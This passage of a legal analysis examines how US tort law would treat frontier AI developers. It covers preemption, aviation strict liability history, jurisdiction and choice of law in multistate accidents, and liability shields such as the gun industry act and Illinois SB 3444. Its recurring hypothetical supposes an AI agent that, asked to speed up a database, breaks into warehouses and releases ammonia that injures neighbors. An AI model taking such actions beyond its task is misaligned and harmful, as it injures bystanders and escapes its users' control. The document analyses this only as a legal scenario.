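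A ruling that frontier AI is an abnormally dangerous activity may be harder to defend as "generally applicable" law than a negligence verdict against one developer, because the ruling creates a legal category for AI rather than deciding a single case. In *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, Bullock (2025) found no court decisions that help much in determining what the phrase would mean for AI, and he expects courts to disagree. He does not discuss tort rulings, but he asks a similar question about laws that never mention AI but happen to burden it more than other technologies. *Riegel* does not settle the question, because the medical device statute had no comparable exception for tort law.

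The result therefore depends on which exception Congress writes. The contrary argument has perhaps an even chance of succeeding under a clause that saves only general laws. It is much weaker under a clause that saves common-law remedies by name, because the victim doesn't have to show that the ruling is general.

Even then, the developer could argue that the draft preserves the common law only as it stood when Congress acted. Congress cannot "abridge or alter" a remedy that does not exist, and no state court appears to have created this one yet. Courts would probably reject this argument because common law develops case by case, and Congress knows this. In *Silkwood*, the Court said Congress had assumed that state remedies would be available "in whatever form they might take".

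A plaintiff's lawyer would still have to define the activity carefully. Calling it training or testing frontier models helps show that it is not in common usage, but also describes the development that the Great American AI Act would protect from state law. A broader definition, such as running software that can break into strangers' computers without instructions, sounds more like general tort law but is more likely to include things that many businesses do. The lawyer might plead both and let the court choose.

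A state legislature that supports its court's ruling should also be cautious about codifying it. A statute would give developers a clear text and could settle questions about insurance, but it could also turn a protected common-law claim into a state law that Congress had barred. The legislature could reduce that risk by leaving the ruling as common law and passing a separate statute on insurance.

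Congress could still deliberately preempt a court ruling. The gun industry's 2005 liability shield covers common-law claims as well as statutory ones, and Congress could write a similar clause for AI. Developers have had little reason to insist on such a clause while they face mostly negligence and product liability suits. That would change if a state supreme court held a developer strictly liable for billions of dollars, and developers would probably start by asking Congress to remove the savings clause for common-law remedies.

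## What happens when only some states impose strict liability

If Congress leaves tort law to the states, some may make AI developers strictly liable while others keep the negligence standard. States were divided in this way over aviation for decades. Some made an airplane's owner pay for any damage it caused on the ground, while others required the victim to prove negligence.

### The Uniform Aeronautics Act

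In August 1922, a national commission that drafts model statutes for the states approved a uniform aviation law. The law made an aircraft's owner "absolutely liable" for injuries and damage on the ground unless the victim had been careless. A pilot who did not own or lease the plane was liable only for negligence. Germany enacted strict liability for aircraft the same month and still has it.

The uniform law applied only in the states that enacted it. North Dakota did so in 1923, while Illinois chose a law "of a radically different design", according to *Aircraft Law of Illinois*, a law review note. The Washington Supreme Court's *Crosby v. Cox Aircraft Company* (1987) counts 23 states that adopted the uniform law. By 1945 only 18 still had its provisions on owners' liability, and by 1987 only six states imposed strict liability. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Prentiss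 v. Nat'l Airlines, Inc* (1953) instead counts at least 24 states that adopted some or all of the uniform law, and at least ten that adopted its strict liability clause.

Support for strict liability in aviation faded mainly because flying became safer and more common. In December 1984, a plane with a newly converted engine ran out of fuel and came down on Douglas Crosby's garage in West Seattle, causing $3,199.89 in damage. The Washington Supreme Court had already extended strict liability to gasoline trailers and crop spraying, but it refused to extend it to aircraft. It reasoned that flying was far safer than driving, that federal regulation and better technology let careful operators control the risk, and that aviation was in common usage. Crosby argued that test flights, at least, were abnormally dangerous. The court disagreed because federal rules covered the testing of new and modified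 aircraft. An AI developer could use the same reasoning to defend its own tests if Congress regulated them as closely.

Section 520A of the second Restatement of Torts made aircraft owners and operators strictly liable for damage on the ground. The Washington judges found no case that had relied on the section, so even a Restatement rule written for one industry may have little effect.

Justice Brachtenbach dissented, objecting that Crosby had taken no part in the flight and would have to pay for an expensive investigation to recover about $3,200. A federal district court in New Jersey had made a similar point in 1953, citing an estimate that victims could find provable evidence of the cause in fewer than a fifth of aviation accidents. The majority in *Crosby* answered that a jury may sometimes infer negligence from the crash itself. Strict liability matters less to victims where courts allow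 that inference, and it is unclear whether they would allow it for AI agents.

The drafters had also tried to replace the 1922 act with a more ambitious 1938 version, which extended strict liability to passengers' injuries, required insurance and capped damages. Godehn, Brophy and colleagues pointed out in *Proposed Law of Airflight* that nine state constitutions prohibited such caps. The replacement does not seem to have been widely adopted, and by 1943 the commission considered the original act obsolete.

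A few states never repealed their version. FindLaw still listed New Jersey's rule in January 2024, and the Delaware Code's *Damage on land; liability* (2023) has nearly the same text. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Damage on land* now makes commercial operators absolutely liable but only presumes other owners liable.

### An accident in Newark and Savannah

An AI accident can involve six states. Suppose the developer in the ammonia case is incorporated in Delaware, has its headquarters in San Francisco and trained its agent in California. The agent runs on servers near Dallas, Texas. A software firm in Tampa, Florida, tells it to speed up a database, and the agent breaks into two cold-storage warehouses, one in Newark, New Jersey, and one in Savannah, Georgia. Ammonia injures one neighbor of each warehouse.

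Suppose also that New Jersey has made developers strictly liable by statute and that the other states have kept negligence. Each neighbor has $2 million in losses, can prove causation, and has a one-in-five chance of proving negligence. A claim is therefore worth $2 million under New Jersey law and $400,000 on average under any other state's law.

### Which courts have power over the developer

A court needs jurisdiction over the developer to decide the case. Under the Constitution's due process clause, a company can face any claim, wherever it arose, in a state where it is "at home". That normally means where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters. Both neighbors can therefore sue in Delaware or California.

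Elsewhere, the company must have deliberately done business in the state, and the claim must "arise out of or relate to" that business. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb Co. v. Superior Court of California, San Francisco County* (SCOTUSblog, 2017), people from other states sued in California over the blood thinner Plavix. They had not bought the drug, taken it or been harmed by it in California, so the U.S. Supreme Court held, 8–1, that California's courts could not hear their claims. Haddad and Igra, in *Bristol-Myers Squibb Co. v. Superior Court of California*, describe the ruling as a restriction on "litigation tourism". Under the ruling, the Savannah neighbor could not sue in New Jersey on the sole ground that the developer has customers there.

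The Newark neighbor would rely on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). Markkaya Gullett died near her Montana home when the tread came off a tire on her Ford Explorer. Ford had originally sold the car in Washington State and argued that Montana's courts had no power over it. The Court disagreed because Ford advertised, sold and serviced Explorers in Montana, and the accident had killed a Montana resident there.

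The developer would answer that the agent was working for a Florida firm and that nobody had aimed it at New Jersey. The Court expressly left open how its rules apply to internet transactions. In 2025, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let a Californian sue the Canadian company Shopify in California over tracking software it allegedly put on his phone. The Newark neighbor could probably sue in New Jersey if the developer had many customers there, but she might have to sue elsewhere if it had none.

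Texas and Florida courts could probably hear both claims, because the developer ran the agent in Texas and supplied it to a customer in Florida.

A company can also consent to a state's jurisdiction by registering to do business there. In *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co.* (2023), a Virginia man sued a railroad in Pennsylvania over cancer that he blamed on his work in Ohio and Virginia. Pennsylvania requires companies that register there to accept suits on "any cause of action". The U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that this requirement does not violate due process. Georgia's highest court had upheld a similar rule. If the developer has registered in both states, the Newark neighbor could sue it in Georgia and the Savannah neighbor could sue it in Pennsylvania.

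Such rules may not last. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in its analysis, *Mallory v. Norfolk Southern Railway Co*, that five justices disapproved of Pennsylvania's statute because of its effect on other states. One of them, Justice Alito, voted for the plaintiff but suggested that the statute might violate the Commerce Clause, a question the Court did not decide.

### Which state's law the court applies

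A court with jurisdiction over the developer may still have to apply another state's law. Each state has its own choice-of-law rules for deciding which state's law applies.

About ten states, including Georgia, apply the law of the place of injury. A Georgia judge would therefore start with New Jersey law for the Newark neighbor and Georgia law for the Savannah neighbor. But Georgia courts follow another state's law on such questions only when that state has a statute. Otherwise they apply the common law as they understand it, a rule the Georgia Supreme Court confirmed in *Coon v. Medical Center* (2017). If New Jersey's courts had created strict liability for AI, a Georgia judge would probably ignore their ruling and require the Newark neighbor to prove negligence. A statute would therefore help a plaintiff suing in Georgia more than a court ruling would, though it may be easier for Congress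 to preempt.

About half the states, including Texas, Florida and New Jersey, use the test in the Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws, which applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. A judge considers where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them was centered. The judge also considers the policies behind each state's law. In an injury case, the judge starts with the law of the place of injury and departs from it only if another state has a more significant relationship.

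The developer would argue that the place of injury was a matter of chance, since the agent could have broken into a warehouse anywhere. New York's highest court accepted this kind of argument in *Kilberg v. Northeast Airlines* (1961), when it refused to apply Massachusetts' $15,000 limit on damages to the death of a New Yorker in a plane crash there. The argument is weaker against the Newark neighbor because she lives in the state where she was hurt. New Jersey plainly has an interest in whether she is compensated, so a Texas or Florida judge would probably apply New Jersey law.

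California uses a third method, comparative impairment. The judge first checks whether the states' laws differ and whether each state has a real interest in applying its own. If so, the judge applies the law of the state whose interests would suffer more if the court applied the other state's law.

Both sides could find support in California's cases. In *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976), a Nevada casino served too much alcohol to two Californians, who drove home and injured a motorcyclist in California. The casino was liable under California law but not under Nevada law. The California Supreme Court applied California law, partly because the casino had advertised for customers in the state. The Newark neighbor would argue that the developer likewise sought business in New Jersey and caused harm there. The developer would cite *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), in which the same court stressed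 a state's interest in regulating conduct within its borders. It would argue that California's negligence law should apply because it trained and tested the agent in California.

### Federal courts and transfers

If the Newark neighbor sues in a New Jersey state court, the developer can probably move the case to a federal court in New Jersey, because the two sides come from different states. The move would not change which state's law applies. In *Klaxon v. Stentor* (1941), the U.S. Supreme Court required federal courts to use the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit. Otherwise the same claim could succeed in a state court and fail in a federal court in the same state.

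The developer might then ask the federal judge to transfer the case to San Francisco, where its engineers and documents are. The California judge would still have to apply New Jersey's choice-of-law rules. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this in *Van Dusen v. Barrack* (1964), after a plane crashed into Boston Harbor during takeoff. Families had sued in Pennsylvania, and the defendants wanted to move the cases to Massachusetts, which limited damages. The Court reasoned that a transfer for convenience should not change which state's law applies.

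Plaintiffs can use this rule too. In *Ferens v. John Deere* (1990), a Pennsylvania farmer who had lost his hand in a harvester missed his own state's deadline for suing. He filed in Mississippi, which allowed more time, then had the case transferred to Pennsylvania and kept Mississippi's deadline. The Savannah neighbor could not get New Jersey law this way. A New Jersey court would have no jurisdiction over her claim, and when a case is transferred for that reason, the first state's law generally does not apply after the transfer.

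| Where the neighbor sues | Newark neighbor | Savannah neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| **New Jersey** | $2 million, if the court has jurisdiction | Court probably lacks jurisdiction |
| **Georgia** | $2 million under a New Jersey statute; probably $400,000 if New Jersey's rule were judge-made | $400,000 |
| **Texas or Florida** | Probably $2 million | $400,000 |
| **California** | $2 million or $400,000, depending on whose interests the judge thinks would suffer more | $400,000 |

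Forum shopping would therefore do little for the Savannah neighbor. She could sue in several courts, but none has a good reason to apply New Jersey law to a Georgia injury. She would benefit much more if California, the developer's home state, adopted strict liability, because she could sue there and ask the court to apply California law. The developer would reply that Georgia law should govern injuries in Georgia, but Georgia has little reason to protect a California company from California law.

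### The ARCH Act's nexus clause

A legislature can also tell its courts when to apply a statute. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, the model state bill on AI catastrophes, does this in a "nexus" clause. The act would apply if a resident suffered the harm, if any of the harm happened in the state, if the developer deployed or sold the model there, or if somebody merely accessed the model from there.

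Suppose New Jersey has enacted the ARCH Act, and a model causes an explosion in Savannah that kills 100 Georgians. The act would apply to all 100 deaths if one person in Trenton had ever opened the model. Under *Bristol-Myers Squibb*, however, New Jersey's courts would usually lack jurisdiction over the families' claims. The families could sue in California, but a California judge would not have to follow New Jersey's choice-of-law rules.

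The clause would matter most if California enacted it. California's courts have jurisdiction over any claim against a developer based there, and, within constitutional limits, they would have to follow their own legislature's instruction instead of comparing the states' interests.

The Constitution's Due Process and Full Faith and Credit Clauses limit such provisions by allowing a state to apply its law only if it has significant contacts with the dispute that give it a real interest in the outcome. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Kansas courts had violated the Constitution by applying Kansas law to thousands of natural gas royalty claims when about 97 percent of the claimants had no apparent connection to Kansas. A user's access to a model in New Jersey is an equally poor reason to apply that state's law to deaths in Georgia. If the developer had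 trained the model in California, the training would give California a much better reason to apply its law than access there would.

The second limit is the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that stops states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. The leading recent case concerns Proposition 12, a California law that bans in-state sales of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever the farm is. Justia's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) explains that California imports almost all its pork, so farms in other states would bear most of the cost. The producers asked for an "almost per se" rule against state laws that have the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule, as Savarese, Schwartz and colleagues note, and the law survived.

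*Ross* supports a state's power to apply strict liability to harm within its borders, even if the rule makes a developer change a model it sells nationwide. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey upheld New Jersey's aircraft statute against a similar challenge in 1953, reasoning that the statute did not affect the movement of planes and that it cost owners money only after an accident. But *Ross* offers much less support for the ARCH Act's access clause, because Proposition 12 covers pork sold in California, while the access clause would cover a Georgia accident involving a Georgia customer.

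The justices also disagreed about how heavy a burden a state may impose. Chief Justice Roberts and three others thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden. Justice Kavanaugh added that such laws might raise questions under other clauses, including Full Faith and Credit, according to the Federalist Society.

*The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* proposes that the validity of state internet laws should depend partly on whether online services can reliably tell which state a user is in. By that standard, a clause covering sales in New Jersey is easier to defend than one covering access from New Jersey. A developer can refuse to sell to customers with New Jersey addresses, but it can't reliably block access from the state because users can disguise their location. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control where people run it.

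The residence part of the clause has a similar problem. If one of the 100 victims in Savannah had been a tourist from Newark, the act would seem to cover the other 99 as well. A court might let New Jersey law govern the tourist's claim but would probably not extend it to the others. The act's severability clause would let a judge strike down only the parts that reach too far. A legislature could avoid the dispute by covering only harm that happens in the state or to its residents, and applying the act separately to each victim.

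### Users' contracts and injured strangers

The Tampa firm agreed to the developer's terms when it signed up. Such terms often specify which state's law will govern and require disputes to go to a particular court or to private arbitration. Courts usually enforce them. In *Carnival Cruise Lines v. Shute* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court enforced a cruise ticket clause that required a Washington couple to sue in Florida.

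A valid forum clause also removes the advantage that plaintiffs get from *Van Dusen*. If a customer sues in New Jersey despite a clause naming San Francisco, a federal judge will normally transfer the case, and under *Atlantic Marine v. District Court* (2013), the California court will apply California's choice-of-law rules. However, many courts will not enforce a governing-law clause if it would violate a fundamental policy of a state with a stronger interest in the dispute.

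The neighbors never agreed to the terms, so the developer generally cannot enforce the terms against them. A customer injured by its own AI agent could therefore have a weaker claim than a stranger injured in the same accident.

The ARCH Act would override contract terms on arbitration, forum and governing law, which would mainly help injured users. The arbitration override would probably fail, because federal arbitration law displaces most state rules against arbitration agreements. The override of forum clauses would also be uncertain in federal court, where federal law largely governs whether they are enforceable.

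### Could one state set the national standard?

Proposition 12 changed farming outside California because producers who wanted to sell pork there had to change how they kept pigs. Strict liability requires no particular change, so a developer can leave its model as it is and pay for the accidents. Whether it adopts a safeguard depends on how much of its liability comes from strict liability states.

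Suppose a developer's agents cause $1 billion in physical harm a year, spread across the states in proportion to population. Victims recover all of their losses in strict liability states and a fifth elsewhere. A safeguard costing $120 million a year would halve the accidents, but juries would not consider the developer negligent for leaving it out.

If every state used negligence, the developer would pay $200 million a year. The safeguard would save it $100 million, less than the safeguard's price, so the developer would not buy it. If only New Jersey, with about 3 percent of the country's population, adopted strict liability for injuries in the state, annual payments would rise to $224 million and the safeguard would save $112 million, still less than its price. If only California, with about 12 percent, did the same, payments would rise to $296 million and the safeguard would save $148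 million. The developer would then buy it, making people in all 50 states safer.

California would have far more influence if its courts also applied strict liability to injuries that California developers caused in other states. The developer would then owe the full $1 billion, and the safeguard would save it $500 million. California matters more for the number of developers based there than for its number of consumers. A developer could weaken California's case for applying its law to injuries elsewhere by moving its headquarters and training to another state, but it would still be liable under California law for injuries in California.

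Leaving a state's market would only partly protect an AI developer from that state's strict liability. In *Ford*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier observation that a company worried about lawsuits in a state can buy insurance, raise its prices or stop doing business there. A carmaker that leaves New Jersey will have fewer accidents there, but the Tampa firm's agent could break into the Newark warehouse even if the developer had no New Jersey customers. Leaving might deprive New Jersey's courts of jurisdiction over the developer. It would also help the developer distinguish *Bernhard*, because the developer would no longer be seeking business in the state. The neighbor could still sue in California and ask the court to apply New Jersey law.

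Developers might leave a state that imposes strict liability, especially a small one, if they feared a very large judgment there. In 2024, Apple and Meta both held back some AI products from the European Union, a far bigger market than New Jersey, and blamed its regulations. But airlines kept flying to New Jersey under its strict liability statute, and Newark became one of the country's busiest airports. An AI developer could also stay and raise its prices. If it charged the same price everywhere, customers in Georgia would help pay for New Jersey's rule, while people injured in Georgia would still have to prove negligence.

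## Liability shields and safe harbors

A legislature that opposes strict liability can block it in advance with a liability shield, a statute that bars or limits claims against an industry. A safe harbor is a liability shield available only to companies that meet stated conditions. A state's shield overrides liability rules made by its own courts. A federal shield can also override state statutes, so Congress could pass one law that stops both state courts and state legislatures from imposing strict liability on frontier AI. Congress has already passed a shield of this kind for the gun industry.

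### The federal gun shield

Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act in October 2005. By then, both cities and victims were suing gun makers, mostly for negligence and public nuisance rather than ultrahazardous activity. In the Act's codified findings, Congress accused these plaintiffs of trying to use the courts to "circumvent the Legislative branch of government" and warned that a "maverick judicial officer or petit jury" might expand liability. Most judges in the handgun cases had already left that decision to legislators, and the Act required the rest to do the same.

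The act bars suits against licensed gun makers and sellers, and their trade associations, over harm from the criminal or unlawful misuse of a gun. It applies to governments as well as private plaintiffs, and to court orders and penalties as well as damages. Courts had to dismiss pending suits immediately. The U.S. Code lists six exceptions:

- a suit against someone convicted of supplying a gun for use in a violent or drug crime;
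- a suit against a seller for negligence per se (breaking a safety law) or for negligent entrustment;
- a suit over harm that a maker or seller caused by knowingly violating a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns;
- a suit for breach of contract or warranty over the purchase;
- a suit over a defect in design or manufacture, unless somebody committed a crime by deliberately firing the gun;
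- a suit by the U.S. attorney general to enforce federal gun laws.

*Is Your Lawsuit a Qualified Civil Liability Action*, a guide from the gun-control group Everytown Law, explains that courts first ask whether a suit meets the general definition of such an action and then whether an exception allows it to proceed. No exception covers strict liability for a dangerous activity. Even if a state's highest court declared that selling handguns to the public is abnormally dangerous, victims of gun crime could not sue on that ground.

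But the shield has gaps. Everytown Law's *PLCAA Manual* (2026) says the shield has led courts to dismiss some meritorious cases, but that many courts have still allowed claims over a company's own wrongdoing. The best-known example is the suit by families of children and teachers killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. Connecticut's highest court let them use the third exception because they alleged that Remington's marketing had violated the state's unfair trade practices statute. The families settled for $73 million in 2022.

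### Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson

The U.S. Supreme Court first interpreted the third exception in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico has one gun store and issues fewer than 50 gun permits a year, but its government says that up to 90 percent of the guns police recover at crime scenes there came from the United States. In 2021 it sued seven American manufacturers, alleging that they had failed to take reasonable care to keep their guns from traffickers.

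Everyone agreed that the shield covered such a claim, so Mexico alleged that the manufacturers had themselves broken federal gun law by aiding and abetting dealers' illegal sales. It claimed that they knowingly supplied rogue dealers, refused to police their distribution networks, and designed guns to appeal to cartels, including a Colt pistol engraved with the image of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but an appeals court revived it.

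All nine justices ruled for the manufacturers. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a company aids a crime only if it takes some active step and wants the crime to succeed. She contrasted two earlier cases. A mail-order pharmacy was guilty because it sold a small-town doctor more than 5,000 morphine tablets a month, when a typical doctor bought 400 a year, and pressed him to buy more. Twitter was not liable for a terrorist attack, because knowing that terrorists used its site and failing to remove enough of their posts was not enough.

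The manufacturers' position was closer to Twitter's, because they sold to distributors rather than directly to dealers, and Mexico had not named the rogue dealers it said they knew about. Kagan added that Mexico's theory would "swallow most of the rule". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a concurrence that Mexico was attacking practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit", as quoted in *Justices reject Mexico’s suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025).

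If Congress copied this shield for AI, it would protect a developer from most claims over a customer's crime. Suppose again that an extortionist rents the agent in the ammonia case and orders it to release the gas. Under *Smith & Wesson*, the neighbor could not win by showing that the developer knew some of its customers were criminals. But AI developers often deal with customers without a distributor and can monitor what those customers do. A developer that kept serving a customer after its staff flagged the account for extortion, and encouraged the customer to buy more, would look more like the pharmacy.

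A shield copied from the gun act would not protect the developer in the original ammonia case, because the act covers misuse by a person and nobody at the software firm misused the agent. It would not cover the Hugging Face attack for the same reason. Developers worried about agents that act on their own would need a different kind of shield.

### A strict liability statute that lost

In 1990 the District of Columbia's council made manufacturers, importers and dealers of assault weapons and machine guns strictly liable when someone fired one in the District and injured or killed a person. Victims did not have to prove negligence or a defect. The council repealed the law the next year, but voters restored it in a referendum. The law's definition of a machine gun included some semi-automatic pistols, so it affected much of the gun industry.

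The District of Columbia and a group of gunshot victims sued Beretta and other gun companies. In April 2005, in *District of Columbia v. Beretta*, the District's highest court threw out their negligence and nuisance claims but let the victims' claims under the strict liability statute go forward. It also let the District try to recover what it had spent on those victims' medical care. The court rejected the companies' argument that the statute unconstitutionally regulated business in other states.

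Congress passed the gun shield six months later. The victims argued that they could still sue under the third exception because the strict liability law was a statute about the sale of guns. In January 2008, the same court ruled against them. The exception requires a knowing violation, and selling the guns could not violate the strict liability law because that law did not forbid or require anything. A company could obey every gun law and still owe damages under the strict liability law. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

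The ruling complicates the argument, based on the pesticide case *Bates*, that strict liability may escape preemption because it does not require companies to do anything. If Congress bars all claims except those over a violation, the victim loses for the same reason, because the company had no requirement to violate. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act would have this problem, since its strict liability section does not prohibit any conduct.

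States that want to hold gun makers liable have therefore written duties into their statutes. In 2021, New York required gun companies to use reasonable controls to keep guns away from criminals, and a federal appeals court upheld the law in 2025 against an industry challenge. The third exception may apply when a company violates this kind of statute, but a plaintiff has to show that the company's controls were unreasonable. The federal shield leaves states some room to impose liability based on fault, but almost none to impose strict liability for gun crime.

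Gun makers' allies in Congress want to close that gap too. The U.S. Senate's *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, would limit the third exception to statutes that impose "specific and concrete obligations" on how companies make, distribute or transfer guns. Dropping marketing from the exception would probably block another suit like the Sandy Hook families'. The draft would also expressly preempt state laws that single out the gun industry for liability, let defendants move cases to federal court, and make losing plaintiffs pay the defendants' legal fees.

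### A shield that California repealed

California gave gun makers a narrower shield in 1983. Under the old section 1714.4 of its Civil Code, a gun was not defective merely because its dangers outweighed its benefits. According to a legislative analysis cited in Baker's *A Farewell to Arms* (2003), one purpose was to "stop at birth" the idea that gun makers owe damages to shooting victims.

Ten years later, Gian Luigi Ferri shot 14 people in a San Francisco office building, killing eight. One of his weapons was a TEC-9, a semi-automatic pistol that was illegal to sell in California. He had bought it in Nevada. Victims' relatives sued the manufacturer, Navegar, claiming that it was negligent to sell such a gun to the general public, not that the gun was defective. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), the California Supreme Court held that the 1983 shield barred this claim as well, because a jury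 would have to weigh the gun's risks against its benefits to decide whether selling it was negligent.

The legislature repealed the shield in response in September 2002. It also amended the state's general negligence statute to clarify that gun makers must use ordinary care in designing, distributing and marketing their products. Baker predicted a flood of successful lawsuits in California, but he also noted that Congress was considering a bill that might restore the immunity. The federal shield ended most of these suits three years after the repeal. In 2009, a federal appeals court held that victims of a 1999 shooting in Los Angeles could not use California's general negligence and nuisance statutes to satisfy the third exception.

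Handgun sales give little reason to think that the 1983 shield saved the industry. Californians bought an average of 270,014 handguns a year in the decade before it and 280,959 a year from 1984 to 2001, a rise of 4 percent, while the state's population grew much faster. But this is weak evidence either way, because almost no plaintiff had won such a suit before 1983, and nobody knows how many would have won without the shield.

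### Illinois SB 3444

State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a shield for frontier developers in February 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it met these conditions:

- It did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
- It published a safety and security protocol and followed it until it released the model.
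- It published a transparency report at release that summarized its risk assessments and what it did about the risks.

A critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have either helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acted "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million.

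The second category resembles the test in Rhode Island's H 8052, but that bill would use the test to hold the developer liable, while SB 3444 would use it to shield the developer from liability.

The protocol would not have to meet any minimum standard. It would need only a "high-level summary" of the developer's testing, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, and the developer could redact trade secrets. The developer would have to explain "whether and how" it uses outside evaluators, but it could truthfully answer that it uses none. The developer also would not lose the shield by abandoning the protocol the day after release.

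A developer with a substantially similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which deals with codes of practice, or by signing an agreement that lets a federal agency test its models and publish information about the results. Compliance with another state's similar framework would also count. OpenAI had earlier raised the idea of recognizing other frameworks with California's governor in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter from its chief global affairs officer.

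These alternatives contain a drafting problem. A developer that uses the European or federal route is "deemed to have complied with subsection (a)", but subsection (a) also contains the condition about intent and recklessness. A reckless developer could therefore argue that signing the European code excuses its recklessness. A judge would probably reject this because "complied" does not naturally describe a state of mind, but the legislature could have avoided the argument by limiting the deemed compliance to the two publication requirements. The European route also requires a developer only to agree to be bound, even if it later breaks that agreement.

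Illinois's liability shield would disappear if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements for frontier developers. A federal transparency law with no shield of its own would therefore restore victims' claims in the state.

### The hundredth victim

SB 3444 would remove liability at about the scale of harm where the ARCH Act would make it strict. Take the earlier explosions that killed 99 and 100 people, with a loss of $5 million per death and a one-in-five chance of proving negligence. Suppose that both fit one of SB 3444's two categories, that nobody else suffered a serious injury, and that the developers had published their documents and were not reckless. Their expected liability would be:

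| | 99 deaths | 100 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| **Negligence law alone** | $99 million | $100 million |
| **ARCH Act** | $99 million | $500 million |
| **SB 3444** | $99 million | $0 |

Under SB 3444, a developer sued by the families of 99 people who died would be better off financially if one more person had died or been seriously injured, because the bill's liability shield starts at 100 deaths and serious injuries combined.

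In the $5 billion warehouse accident, the developer would owe the families of the 120 dead nothing, even if they proved that it had tested the agent carelessly, because the agent acted on its own and the same act by a human would have been a crime. People with minor injuries might still be able to sue, since the definition of critical harm mentions only death, serious injury and property damage. The neighbor in the original ammonia case could also sue, because one person's burned lungs fall far below the threshold.

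An Illinois shield would mainly protect developers from claims over injuries in Illinois, because courts in other states would normally have no reason to apply it to accidents that happened elsewhere. Only Congress could give developers the nationwide protection that gun makers have.

### OpenAI's support and its reversal

Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the bill on OpenAI's behalf, arguing against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules and calling for a federal framework. According to Tolomia's April 2026 article, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, spokesperson Jamie Radice said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology.

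Anthropic opposed the bill. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". He exaggerated, since the bill kept liability for reckless developers and for smaller accidents. Lior told Munis that fault typically does not matter for highly dangerous activities, and that victims would find it very hard to prove intent when AI was involved. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for so little.

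In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that OpenAI did "not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She said the company had backed the bill as a step toward consistent national safety standards, and that some people had mistaken its silence about the safe harbor for an endorsement. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints the statement from the newsletter Transformer.

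That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. Under SB 3444, publishing a protocol and a report was only a condition of the shield, so without the shield the bill would have required almost nothing. Still, the public statements from April quoted in news reports do not specifically defend the shield, and OpenAI may have cared more about the provisions recognizing federal and European standards.

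Illinois's SB 3444 never left committee. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) page. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. It requires annual outside audits of the leading developers' safety frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audits start in 2028, and only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)). Illinois thus adopted a stronger version of SB 3444's transparency rules without giving developers a liability shield in return.

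### What other safe harbors ask and offer

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in 2025. It would protect developers from liability for a model's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or an engineer, uses the model. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that the professional would be fully responsible for the result. To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish and update documentation on the model's training data, limitations and known failures.

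If a radiologist relied on a model that missed a tumor, the patient would sue the radiologist, who probably has malpractice insurance. The RISE Act would not protect the developer in the ammonia case unless the software firm's engineers counted as licensed professionals, which most programmers are not.

California's SB 813, as amended in May 2025, would have let the state's attorney general charter private organizations to audit developers. A developer that passed would receive a certificate it could use as an affirmative defense (one the defendant must raise and prove) in suits over personal injury or property damage. The organizations could suspend or revoke certificates, and the attorney general could revoke an organization's charter.

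Maryland's HB 712, introduced in February 2026, offers much less. The Maryland General Assembly's *Civil Actions* (2026) would create product liability claims for AI and presume that a system is not dangerous or defective if its developer had:

- tested and audited it in line with the industry's best practices, and documented this;
- reduced foreseeable risks "to the extent possible";
- told business customers and consumers about the risks;
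- considered and reduced risks to minors, if they were likely to use it.

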